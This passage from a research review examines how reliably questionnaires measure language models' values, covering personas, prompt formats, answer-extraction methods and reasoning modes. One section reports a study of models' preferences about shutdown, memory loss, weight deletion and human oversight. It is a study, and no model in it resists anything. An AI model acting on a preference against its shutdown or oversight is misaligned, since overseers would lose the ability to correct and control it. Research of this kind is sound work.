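| Demographic | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Persona | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Name | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Value anchor | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The value anchor came closest to people, or tied for closest, in five of the six models, and in all six at temperature zero. The other prompts had less consistent effects. A surname brought Gemma 2 9B almost as close to the human map as a value anchor did, but brought Llama 3.1 70B no closer than the basic prompt did.

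The value anchor works because a model told to stress one value also rates the neighbouring values on the circle highly and the opposite ones low. When Rozen and colleagues averaged the scores by distance from the anchored value, most models' averages resembled a sine wave. Neighbouring values therefore rise and fall together across runs with different anchors, which produces the human-like correlations.

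The value anchor prompt mentions only one value, so the model must fill in the others from what it has learned about people. This makes the prompt useful for simulating a varied population, but it does not show which values the model stresses without an anchor. The basic prompt is a closer test of that, but it produced either almost no variation between runs or inconsistent ratings of items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot be treated as 'individuals' holding a coherent set of value priorities".

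### Answering honestly or making a good impression

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models (three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) the same personality questionnaire under two instructions. One told the model to be "as honest as possible", and the other told it to present itself "in the best possible light". Each model answered as 50 invented people whose levels on the Big Five traits the researchers had set in advance.

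For every invented person, Okada and colleagues subtracted the trait score under the honest instruction from the one under the flattering instruction, and reversed the sign for neuroticism. They summarised these differences, Δ, as an effect size:

$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta}$$

A positive $d_z$ means that the scores moved in the socially desirable direction. Its size depends on how large and how uniform the shift is. An average shift of 1 point gives a $d_z$ of 2 if the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.5, and a $d_z$ of 0.5 if it is 2.

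With ordinary seven-point ratings, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, and every shift was statistically significant. The shifts were similar in size to those in studies where people were told to fake. This shows that models can follow an instruction to fake, but not how flattering their answers are in an ordinary test. The researchers did not test the models without instructions to answer honestly or to fake, so they could not measure whether the models' usual answers are closer to the honest or the flattering ones.

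Okada and colleagues also tried a format that makes it difficult for a model to flatter itself. Psychologists call it forced choice, which here means comparing statements, not merely having to pick an option. The model saw two statements about different traits and chose a point from 1 ("LEFT statement describes me much more accurately") to 7 (the same for the right statement). The researchers matched the statements for social desirability so that neither was obviously the better answer. For example, they paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure".

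GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale, 30 times each, so that statements of similar desirability could be paired. The two statements in a pair differed by at most 0.18 points. In a separate check with 100 adjectives, the models' desirability ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

Answers that weigh two statements against each other can't simply be added up, because every point for one statement counts against the other. The total is therefore the same for all respondents, much as centred scores always add up to about zero. Okada and colleagues instead used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a respondent's trait levels from the whole pattern of answers. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

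A format could also reduce the measured shift by hiding every difference between respondents, since a model can choose the middle option, "About the same", for each pair. The researchers checked for this by comparing the estimated traits with those they had assigned to the invented people. With matched pairs, the correlations were mostly at least 0.50, though ratings often recovered the traits better. This may be partly because the pairs provided only 30 answers, compared with 60 ratings. Noisier scores also increase the standard deviation in the formula, which lowers $d_z$ even if the average shift stays the same. Noise cannot fully explain the smaller shifts, because the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved much less with pairs.

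Refusals had little influence on these results. The researchers accepted only replies with the right number of ratings and re-sent the same prompt up to three times if a reply failed. No failures remained after these retries.

Matched pairs would be harder to construct for a value questionnaire than for a personality questionnaire. Personality items are about what someone is like, and a flattering answer hides the truth, whereas value items are about what someone considers important, which is close to what they find desirable. Pairing items that everyone finds equally desirable may therefore remove the differences in priorities that the PVQ is meant to measure.

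### Do personas move the answers?

Lee and colleagues argue that personas change models' answers surprisingly little. They had seven models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, answer the PVQ-RR and the MFQ-30 while playing 200 randomly described people. On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single option. Average scores from three separately drawn sets of 200 personas correlated at 0.99 or more.

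That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Three large random samples from the same list of ages, religions and occupations contain nearly the same mixture of people, so their average answers would be similar even if each description strongly affected the answers.

The results for separate moral foundations are more informative. Lee and colleagues defined an inertia index from the shares $p_1$ to $p_6$ of answers that fall on the six options:

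$$I = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 6}$$

It is 1 if all personas choose the same option and 0 if the answers spread evenly over all six. An even split between two options gives 0.61. They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the answers with a persona differ from those without one. The table gives averages over the seven models for the MFQ-30.

| Foundation | Inertia index | Divergence from answers without a persona | Share of the two most common options |
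|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 90.6% |
| Care | 0.46 | 0.29 | 88.5% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68.1% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66.0% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 61.9% |

Personas barely changed scores on care and fairness but clearly changed scores on the other three foundations. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to training that rewards harmlessness and fairness. The questionnaire items may also contribute, since few people of any background would deny that hurting a defenceless animal is very wrong.

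Some persona attributes affected the scores more than others. In three models, the average rating for tradition on the PVQ-RR was 2.48 for personas without a religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had a much smaller effect on universalism, and a persona's sex had almost none on any value. Lee and colleagues caution that the models may be reproducing stereotypes about religious people.

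The researchers also considered whether their instruction to always choose a letter had created the stability. They found the order of the values was similar with and without personas, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, and concluded that forcing a choice reveals an order already present in the model. But this comparison varied the personas, not the instruction. To test the effect of forcing a choice, they also needed answers from prompts without that instruction.

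Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a persona from random variation. They gave the MFQ-30 to 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model answered every item ten times for each of 100 personas, one item at a time and at temperature 0.1. The researchers calculated how much the ten answers varied within each persona and how much the average answers varied between personas.

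Models differed widely on the first measure. On a scale from 0 to 5, the standard deviation within a persona was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 points for DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. The company that made the model accounted for 96% of the variation between models (on a logarithmic scale), which Costa and colleagues take as a sign that the final stages of training determine how steady a model's answers are. These differences were measured at a low temperature. Answers from the five OpenAI models that they tested at several temperatures became much less steady as the temperature rose.

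Models differed far less in how strongly they responded to personas, with standard deviations between personas ranging from 0.66 to 1.04 points. Even if the least responsive model were also the noisiest, its answers would vary about twice as much between personas as between repetitions.

These results are compatible with the inertia that Lee and colleagues describe, although they seem to contradict it. Suppose 66% of answers fall evenly on two adjacent options, as they roughly did for authority, and the rest fall on the next option on either side. The standard deviation is then about 1 point, as large as the persona effects that Costa and colleagues found. Researchers could therefore see inertia in these answers if they counted how many share an option, but responsiveness if they measured the distance between personas. The studies also used different models, and one described personas with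 lists of demographic attributes while the other used short character descriptions.

### Instability or an instruction obeyed?

A change in scores is a sign of instability only if the old and new instructions ask for the same thing. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view", though nothing in the request called for a different answer. When Okada and colleagues tell a model to look good, improved scores are the expected result because the model is doing what they asked.

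Persona prompts need two checks. Scores should differ more between personas than between repeated answers for one persona, which is what Costa and colleagues measured. Scores should also move in the direction the persona's description implies. Okada and colleagues could test this because they had set each invented person's traits. A random list of attributes doesn't specify which traits the scores should show. If an Orthodox persona scores high on tradition, for example, a researcher needs data from real Orthodox Christians to tell whether the simulation is accurate or exaggerated.

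When an instruction forces a model that normally presents both sides to pick an answer, and it picks "agree", it has followed the instruction, so the answer shows what it does when it must choose. But if two forcing instructions differ only in their threats, the task is the same, and any difference between the resulting profiles counts as instability.

System prompts raise the same problem in practice, because companies use them to turn a general model into a tutor, a mental-health chatbot or a game character. A system prompt that asks for strict respect for rules should raise conformity scores. If a prompt only names the product and the scores still change, the company did not ask for that change, but its users will still use the changed model. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in the settings where people use them and limiting claims to those settings. A profile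 collected with an empty system prompt, such as the one in the European Social Survey study, describes the model before a company has added its own instructions.

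## Does it matter how the answer is read from the model?

The same prompt and model can produce different scores depending on how the researcher converts the model's output into a rating. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight conversion methods in *Survey Response Generation* and noted that published studies often describe this step too briefly for others to repeat it.

### From output to rating

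The simplest method is to ask the model for one number or phrase and have a program search the reply for a listed option. Replies without a listed option count as invalid, so the method depends on whether the model complies.

Constrained decoding removes that dependence. Before the model writes each token, the software gives zero probability to every token that could not lead to a listed option and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Every reply is then valid, even from a model that would otherwise have refused almost every time. In one variant, which Ahnert and colleagues call a verbalised distribution, the model must write a probability for each option instead of choosing one.

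Researchers can read the probabilities of a reply's first token, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, without having the model write a reply. They rescale the probabilities of the labels A to F so that they add up to 1. A single call gives the whole distribution, whereas sampling gives one answer per call. But companies don't always provide these probabilities, and OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens. The result can also depend on which version of a label is read, because a model treats "A" and "A" with a space in front as different tokens. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* that reading one instead of the other could change the preferred answer on more than half of the questions.

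With free text, the model answers in its own words, and the same model or another then matches that answer to one of the options in response to a second prompt. The model can qualify its answer or argue both sides, because the answer is put into a category only in the second step.

The remaining method measures how probable the model finds a complete text that the researcher supplies, such as "E. Like me". The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts usually come out as less probable. Shen and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the inverse of a quantity called perplexity, and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

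$$s_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}, \qquad m_i = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n_i} p_{i,t}\right)^{1/n_i}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in option $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in that option.

### One item, three scores

Suppose a model rates the PVQ item about forming one's views independently. It begins 40% of its replies with a letter and the other 60% with a sentence. The replies that begin with a sentence end in "somewhat like me" in 50% of all replies and in "like me" in 10%. For the whole-answer method, assume that each word is one token, as is the full stop, and that the model always copies the rest of an option after writing its letter. The numbers are invented.

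| Option | Tokens in the option | Probability of the letter as first token | First-token share | Whole-answer share | Share of free-text replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Not like me at all | 7 | 0.004 | 1% | 14% | 0.4% |
| B. Not like me | 5 | 0.004 | 1% | 10% | 0.4% |
| C. A little like me | 6 | 0.012 | 3% | 15% | 1.2% |
| D. Somewhat like me | 5 | 0.100 | 25% | 20% | 60% |
| E. Like me | 4 | 0.240 | 60% | 22% | 34% |
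| F. Very much like me | 6 | 0.040 | 10% | 18% | 4% |
| Average score | | | 4.72 | 3.80 | 4.39 |

The first-token method counts only the replies that begin with a letter, and E is the most common answer among those. When replies written as sentences are counted too, D becomes the most common. This happens with real models as well. Ahnert and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, in which the most probable first token often did not match what the model went on to write.

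The whole-answer method flattens the distribution because it averages one uncertain token with several certain ones. It also favours longer options, so A gets a larger share than B even though their first tokens have the same probability.

Constrained decoding would produce the same shares as the first-token method. So would instructing the model to reply with one letter and discarding every reply that didn't comply. Shen and colleagues instead divide a reply without a recognisable label equally among all the options, which would give an average of 3.99 in this example.

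Sampling a few replies can also miss less likely answers. Shen and colleagues note that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at temperature 0.7. With two options, that temperature reduces the 10% to about 4%, so the chance of missing it five times is 0.96^5, or about 81%.

### Which methods withstand a change of prompt?

Shen and colleagues compared first-token probabilities, whole-answer probabilities and free text on 206 WVS questions. They tested ten open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and untuned versions of some. For free text, they drew ten replies per question and searched them for an option label. They asked each question in three styles: with a plain instruction, after a worked example about which animal lives in water, and with the start of the reply already filled in ("Certainly! I would select option"). They also reversed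 the labels or replaced the letters with numbers.

All three methods gave unstable answers. With first-token probabilities, changing the prompt style changed the preferred answer on 14% of questions for Qwen2.5 72B, 22% for Llama 3.1 70B and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then rotated the options through every position to estimate how much each model favoured each label. Removing that preference lowered the rates to 12%, 18% and 27%. Free-text answers were no more stable than first-token answers when the prompt style changed, but in the Llama and Qwen models they were more stable when the option labels or order changed.

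The whole-answer method was the steadiest overall, but part of its advantage is probably arithmetic. Suppose one prompt gives two options first-token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another prompt reverses them. If each option has four tokens and the last three are certain, the whole-answer shares are 63% and 37% under the first prompt and reversed under the second. The preferred answer flips under both methods, but the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions is about two thirds smaller with whole answers. The results fit this explanation. The whole-answer method had the smaller distance in every model, but it changed the preferred answer less often only in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

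Ahnert and colleagues found a larger gap between methods. They tested ten setups of open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families with four layouts of the answer options (with or without letters, in the original or reversed order). They measured agreement across layouts with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with constrained choice and 0.76 with free text classified afterwards. The two studies measured different changes. Ahnert and colleagues also had the models predict how particular people would answer, which may produce firmer answers than asking a model for its own view. Neither result supports relying on first-token probabilities from a single layout.

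### Agreement with people is a different test

Ahnert and colleagues mainly wanted to find the method that best predicts human answers. They gave the models descriptions of real respondents from a 2016 American election survey, German election surveys from 2017 and 2025, and a 2021 Pew survey of Americans. The system prompt told the model to act as a political scientist predicting responses. The study produced 32 million simulated answers.

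The table shows each method's improvement over first-token probabilities in F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score is higher when a method predicts every option well, including rare ones. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Method | US election 2016 | German election 2017 | German election 2025 | Pew survey 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained choice | 0.148* | 0.242* | 0.218* | 0.015 |
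| Verbalised distribution | 0.118* | 0.233* | 0.216* | 0.011 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.127* | 0.215* | 0.184* | 0.037* |
| First token after a fixed prefix ("My answer is") | 0.013 | 0.069* | 0.059 | −0.021* |

Kreutner and colleagues report results from more than 40 million answers in *QSTN*, but 32 million of these are the same runs. The rest come from their comparison of single items, batteries and chats. For the shared runs, they measure how far the simulated answers of a group, such as women or the residents of one state, lie from the group's real answers. This total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Compared with constrained choice, verbalised distributions reduced it by 0.074 on the American election, 0.057 on the German election of 2017 and 0.168 on the Pew survey. The difference for the German election of 2025 was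 not significant.

Both papers advise against using first-token probabilities, but they base this mostly on election questions, where the options are parties or candidates. The Pew survey is the only one of the four with an ordered answer scale, like that of a value questionnaire. On that survey, constrained choice was no better than first-token probabilities at predicting individuals, and first-token probabilities came closer to the real answers of groups, by 0.049.

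These scores measure agreement with human answers, not the model's own values. A model can accurately predict a Trump voter's ballot without preferring Trump. Ahnert and colleagues make this distinction and leave open whether their results hold for studies of the models themselves. Asking for a verbalised distribution is a good way to get a forecast about a population, but using it to study a model's own priorities would mean asking the model to predict its own answers.

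Shen and colleagues also tested whether the methods respond to information about a person. They added one of six countries to the prompt and compared the answers with that country's WVS data. The first-token distributions usually moved closest to the human ones, while the free-text distributions barely moved for Falcon, Mistral and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers conclude that generated text fails to capture a change in the model. But users see only the text, so they would hardly notice the change.

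### Do the ratings predict what else the model does?

A questionnaire score is more useful if it predicts other behaviour. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write everyday scenarios for the WVS questions, each with two possible actions. In one, for the question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the character either prepares a room or looks for a care home nearby. The models rated how much they favoured each action, and the researchers correlated those ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to the matching survey answers.

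No method of reading the answer was clearly better at predicting the action ratings. The correlations between survey answers and action ratings were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and some smaller models had no correlation or a negative one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation was 0.33 with either first tokens or whole answers, so the survey answers explain about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Free text gave the highest correlations for Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, about 0.4, but not for the other models. The action ratings are also self-reports, so the experiment does not test what a model would do or write for a user.

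*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ratings, choices and generated text. It gave 5,144 situations to 35 setups of open models, of which 20 were instruction-tuned and 15 were not. Each model first rated every proposed response separately on a six-level approval scale. It then chose between pairs of responses, seeing each pair in both orders, and finally wrote its own answer without seeing the proposed responses. A separate part of the study used the 40 items of the PVQ.

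One case shows the effects most clearly. When GLM-4.7 rated five responses to one situation separately, it gave the highest rating to one about support and financial advice. When it compared the responses in pairs, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. The model's own answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

Across all the situations, 17 setups had usable data. Their ratings predicted their choices in about 73% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Chetvergov and colleagues checked whether this link held across four collections of situations and consider it established for only ten of the setups, all instruction-tuned. The order of the two responses affected the choice in all 18 setups where this could be tested.

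To compare value profiles, the researchers converted the responses into scores for the ten Schwartz values. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and generated text, and 0.43 between ratings and generated text. It was 0.04 between the PVQ and generated text, based on 14 setups.

The figures for generated text also depend on the program that assigns values to it. The researchers tried five ways of scoring the same answers. One found no value in 47% of them, while another found several values in 96%. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on which values 200 of the answers expressed (Fleiss's kappa of 0.42). A low correlation with generated text may therefore come from poor scoring as well as from the model. Comparing ratings with choices avoids this problem because the model picks from fixed responses.

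### Are the items too easy to recognise?

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason why models' questionnaire answers differ from their ordinary replies. They tested eight open models, a small and a large version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. Each model filled in the PVQ-40, the PVQ-21 and two Big Five personality questionnaires, with the answer scale in both directions.

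The comparison used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions from chatbot users and advice columns, with five written replies to each. Earlier, 681 people had completed the PVQ-21 and a personality questionnaire and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. If people who valued benevolence tended to identify with a reply, the dataset links that reply to benevolence. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each model found each reply and averaged the results for every value:

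$$V_c = \frac{L_{c,1} + L_{c,2} + \dots + L_{c,n_c}}{n_c}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of questions with at least one reply linked to value $c$. For each of these questions, $L$ is the average log probability of the full replies linked to $c$, so every question counts equally. The formula doesn't correct for length, which tends to lower the scores of values with long replies, but the main result held when the researchers repeated the analysis per token.

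The rankings of the ten values from the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 correlated at 0.74 on average. The rankings from the PVQ-40 and from reply probabilities correlated at only 0.31, ranging from −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower by reply probability than on the questionnaire.

The wording of the items may explain this. Song and colleagues showed models an item with the definition of a value and asked whether the item measured it. On an accuracy score from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.69 for PVQ-40 items and 0.09 for the Value Portrait replies. The subject of a PVQ item is almost explicit, so a model can recognise that three items concern tradition and answer all three alike without any general tendency to favour tradition.

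To test this, the researchers rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious. On the personality questionnaire, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They then measured $\eta^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the target trait or value explains. On the personality questionnaire it fell from 0.49 to 0.24, and it dropped in all eight models. On the PVQ-40 it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, but it dropped in only five of the eight models, and the change could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Random groups of PVQ-40 items would give about 0.23, so much of the consistency remained. The explanation is therefore well supported for personality items and less certain for values.

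Instruction tuning also had a smaller effect on the rewritten items. In four pairs of tuned and untuned models, tuning raised $\eta^2$ on the original PVQ-40 from 0.42 to 0.61 but left it at 0.45 on the rewritten version. When models answered as members of groups, such as people over 80 or left-wing voters, their PVQ-40 scores generally moved in the same direction as those of the real groups in the European Social Survey, but more than three times as far. The reply probabilities did not follow the human pattern at all.

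### How much of a preference belongs to the format?

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, separated the effect of the prompt format from that of the model. His subject was how AI systems would like to be treated, not human values. He put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, losing memory between conversations and human oversight, to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He asked about every outcome in five formats, five times each:

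- a choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of the model's own choice between two outcomes
- a game in which the model collects points until the attached outcome becomes too strong, with the strength given in numbers
- the same game with the strength described in words
- a direct request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another

Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers, so the main result comes from the other five. Hung split the variation in scores into parts. One part, $\sigma^2_{MO}$, covers differences between models in how they rank the outcomes that persist in every format. Another, $\sigma^2_{MFO}$, covers differences that change with the format. The share that depends on the format is

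$$\frac{\sigma^2_{MFO}}{\sigma^2_{MFO} + \sigma^2_{MO}} = \frac{0.196}{0.196 + 0.028} = 0.876$$

or 87.6%. Simulated data without any effect of format gave an average of 28%, so the result is not just an artefact of the calculation. Leaving out single models, single formats or four of the outcomes produced values between 78% and 93%.

The same method estimates how well a profile would generalise to other formats. With five formats and five repetitions, the coefficient was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Doubling the formats would raise the coefficient to 0.52, while doubling the repetitions would raise it only to 0.38. For a value questionnaire, this suggests dividing a fixed number of calls among several formats instead of repeating one. The exact numbers come from preferences about shutdown and may not hold for ratings of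 tradition or benevolence.

The 87.6% refers only to differences between models. The ranking of outcomes that all five models shared across formats accounted for 17.9% of the total variation, compared with 2.7% for stable differences between models. A researcher could therefore learn something about the models' shared preferences from such data, but little about how the models differ.

### Unstable values or different measures?

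Hung found that rankings of 15 outcomes agreed between similar question formats but not between different ones, a pattern that random variation in a model's answers would not produce. Choices and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and the two point-collecting games, one in numbers and one in words, correlated at 0.86. But the choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical game and at −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung had to write part of the verbal game's wording himself and does not rule out a reversed scale there, which could explain the negative correlation but not the one near zero.

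A model may still have stable priorities when two measures of them disagree. Someone can approve of two proposals and still choose one over the other, so ratings and choices measure different things. The probability of a reply differs even more from both, since it also depends on the reply's length and vocabulary and on how people usually answer such a question. Chetvergov and colleagues' ratings and choices, which concern the same responses, agree with each other much better than the PVQ agrees with generated text.

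Noise also lowers correlations. The highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If we take the PVQ-40's correlation with the PVQ-21, 0.74, as its reliability, and assume a reliability of 0.3 for the profile from reply probabilities, that limit is about 0.47. The observed correlation of 0.31 would then reflect a fairly strong relationship, weakened by noise. The reply probabilities may well be that noisy, since the value linked to a reply explained no more of their variation than random labels would.

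Song and colleagues answer that, in a part of the human sample set aside for the test, people's questionnaire profiles did predict which of the same replies they found similar to their own thinking. But those people were rating replies, not writing them, so the result doesn't show that questionnaire scores would predict the wording of people's own advice. The corresponding test for a model would be to have it rate the replies too, which is closer to the separate ratings in the study by Chetvergov and colleagues.

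The mismatch matters more when a published claim goes beyond the answer format used to test the model. A PVQ profile can describe how a model rates portraits of people, and that description may be repeatable. But a claim that the model will favour benevolence when it gives advice needs evidence from the advice it gives, and the low correlations are a reason not to assume it. So are the essays that Röttger and colleagues collected, in which models often rejected statements they had accepted in multiple-choice form.

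Some preferences are consistent across formats. In Hung's data, the coefficient for human oversight was 0.89, so models that accepted oversight more willingly than others in one format tended to do so in the rest. For weight deletion, the coefficient was 0, and the differences between models depended entirely on how he asked.

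## Does reasoning before answering change the scores?

A model can answer a questionnaire item with only a rating, or it can write an explanation first. The explanation becomes part of the text from which the model calculates its rating, so it can change that rating. Most published profiles are probably based on ratings given without an explanation. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that tested language models with standard surveys, and 22 of them asked for an option or a score instead of free text. Many newer models, however, write out long reasoning before they reply to ordinary users.

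### Three ways to add reasoning

Researchers can ask an ordinary model to explain its reasoning before answering by adding a sentence such as "Let's think step by step", a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same, so different training cannot explain a change in the scores. But the added sentence can change a score even if the explanation has no effect. To separate the two effects, a researcher could also ask for the rating first and the explanation afterwards. The instruction would be nearly the same, but the explanation could no longer influence the rating.

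Many newer models also have a thinking mode, which users can turn on to make the model write reasoning before it replies. Comparing scores with the mode on and off is the cleanest of the comparisons, because the weights and prompt stay the same. However, the developer decides how much reasoning each setting produces, and the lowest setting may not turn reasoning off completely.

Finally, researchers sometimes compare a reasoning model with a different model, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. Both have 671 billion parameters, but R1 had extra training in reasoning, which may also have changed how it answers questions about values. If their scores differ, the cause could be reasoning before answering or the extra training.

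### A different average or a wider spread

Reasoning can change a model's average rating, the spread of its ratings over repeated runs, or both. The spread has two sources once the model writes an explanation first. If $A$ is the rating and $R$ the explanation, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid R)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[A \mid R])$$

The first term is the model's remaining indecision after it has written an explanation. The second measures how much the expected rating differs from one explanation to the next. In this invented example, a model rates one item many times on a five-point scale:

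| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a rating of 3 | 10% | 25% |
| Runs with a rating of 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Runs with a rating of 5 | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Suppose that each explanation in the last column always leads to one particular rating, so all the variation comes from which explanation the model writes. A profile averaged over hundreds of runs would be the same in both columns, but a researcher who asked only once would miss the typical answer half the time instead of a fifth of the time. If every explanation instead led to a 5, the average would rise by a full point and the ratings would not vary.

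### Do Schwartz value scores shift?

The largest test of how reasoning affects value scores is *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers gave 242 World Values Survey (WVS) items to 106 models. For each item, they decided which of the ten Schwartz values an answer supports or opposes, then combined the answers into a score for each value. Every item appeared in 625 contexts describing different economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchies. They tested reasoning through chain-of-thought prompting, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

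They conclude that reasoning pushes models towards self-enhancement and conservation. The largest average increases were in hedonism (+0.056) and achievement (+0.047), but power, which also belongs to self-enhancement, fell slightly (−0.014).

The shifts are also small. In the same study's steering experiments, 0.15 counts as a low score and 0.85 as a high one. Zhang and colleagues count a shift as meaningful only if it exceeds a threshold based on typical differences between countries, and their results imply a threshold of about 0.2. The largest average effect of reasoning is about a quarter of that threshold.

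Averages over many models can hide larger shifts in opposite directions. The step-by-step prompt shifted the scores of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B on individual values by 0.07 to 0.75. On a different dataset, meant for safety training, the shifts in the same two models ranged from 0 to 0.25, and more than half were below 0.05. The effect of reasoning on these models therefore depended heavily on the questions.

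The ten scores also may not measure what the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures. The average human respondent in this study scores highest on universalism, power and conformity, whereas people usually rank power last on the PVQ. Some WVS items that count towards power probably measure something else, such as respect for authority, so a change in this power score may not carry over to the PVQ.

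Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly the contexts moved the scores, with and without reasoning. They put the effects of the four kinds of context on the ten values into a table of 40 numbers, $\chi_{d,i}$, and summarised it as

$$\|\chi\| = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{10}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\chi_{d,i}^2}$$

This sum fell from 1.58 to 1.39 when the models reasoned. The paper calls this a drop of 8%, but (1.58 − 1.39)/1.58 is 12%, which matches the ratio of 0.88 it uses elsewhere. Reasoning made the scores less sensitive to economic conditions, norms and hierarchy, whose effects shrank by 10% to 14%, but more sensitive to descriptions of danger, as the effect of risk grew by 13%.

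### Reasons for a rating

Khan and colleagues ran a simulated hiring task in which models chose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. In one version, the prompt asked for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating. This changed the ratings significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions, with effects of 0.770 for long- or short-term orientation, 0.487 for indulgence and 0.283 for masculinity. The effects on the other three ranged from 0.015 to 0.298 and were not significant. Most of the six effects were far larger than those of scale length in the same task, which were all below 0.09.

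The size of these effects is hard to interpret. The formula that Khan and colleagues print cannot give more than 0.5 for two equally large groups with ratings from 0 to 1, so the 0.770 must come from a wider range of ratings or another calculation. The effects also have no sign, so they do not show which kind of letter the models came to prefer.

A bigger problem is that the prompt tells the model to explain before rating, but its answer template puts the rating above the reasoning. A model that followed the template would choose its rating first, so the explanation could not affect it. Any change in scores would then come from the instruction, perhaps because the model rates differently when it will have to justify its rating. The experiment therefore shows that asking for reasons changes the scores, but it can't show that reasoning before answering does.

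### Thinking mode on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, May 2026) compared thinking mode with instant answers in five recent models. It used 100 moral scenarios that Madur wrote, such as trolley problems and dilemmas about autonomous weapons, rather than a questionnaire. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode, giving a yes-or-no verdict and naming the ethical theory behind it, such as utilitarianism. Both modes used the same prompt, which asked for two or three sentences of reasoning after the verdict, so the instant verdicts probably did not depend on that reasoning.

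The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per call in thinking mode and the share of scenarios where the majority answer differed between the modes.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

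Few verdicts changed, and some would have changed even in the same mode, since repeated answers in one mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The models that reasoned most also changed most, but five models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between them. Claude's 33 tokens are about two sentences. Reasoning can't be turned off completely in Gemini 3 Flash, so its "instant" answers used the minimal level, which may explain why its verdicts hardly changed.

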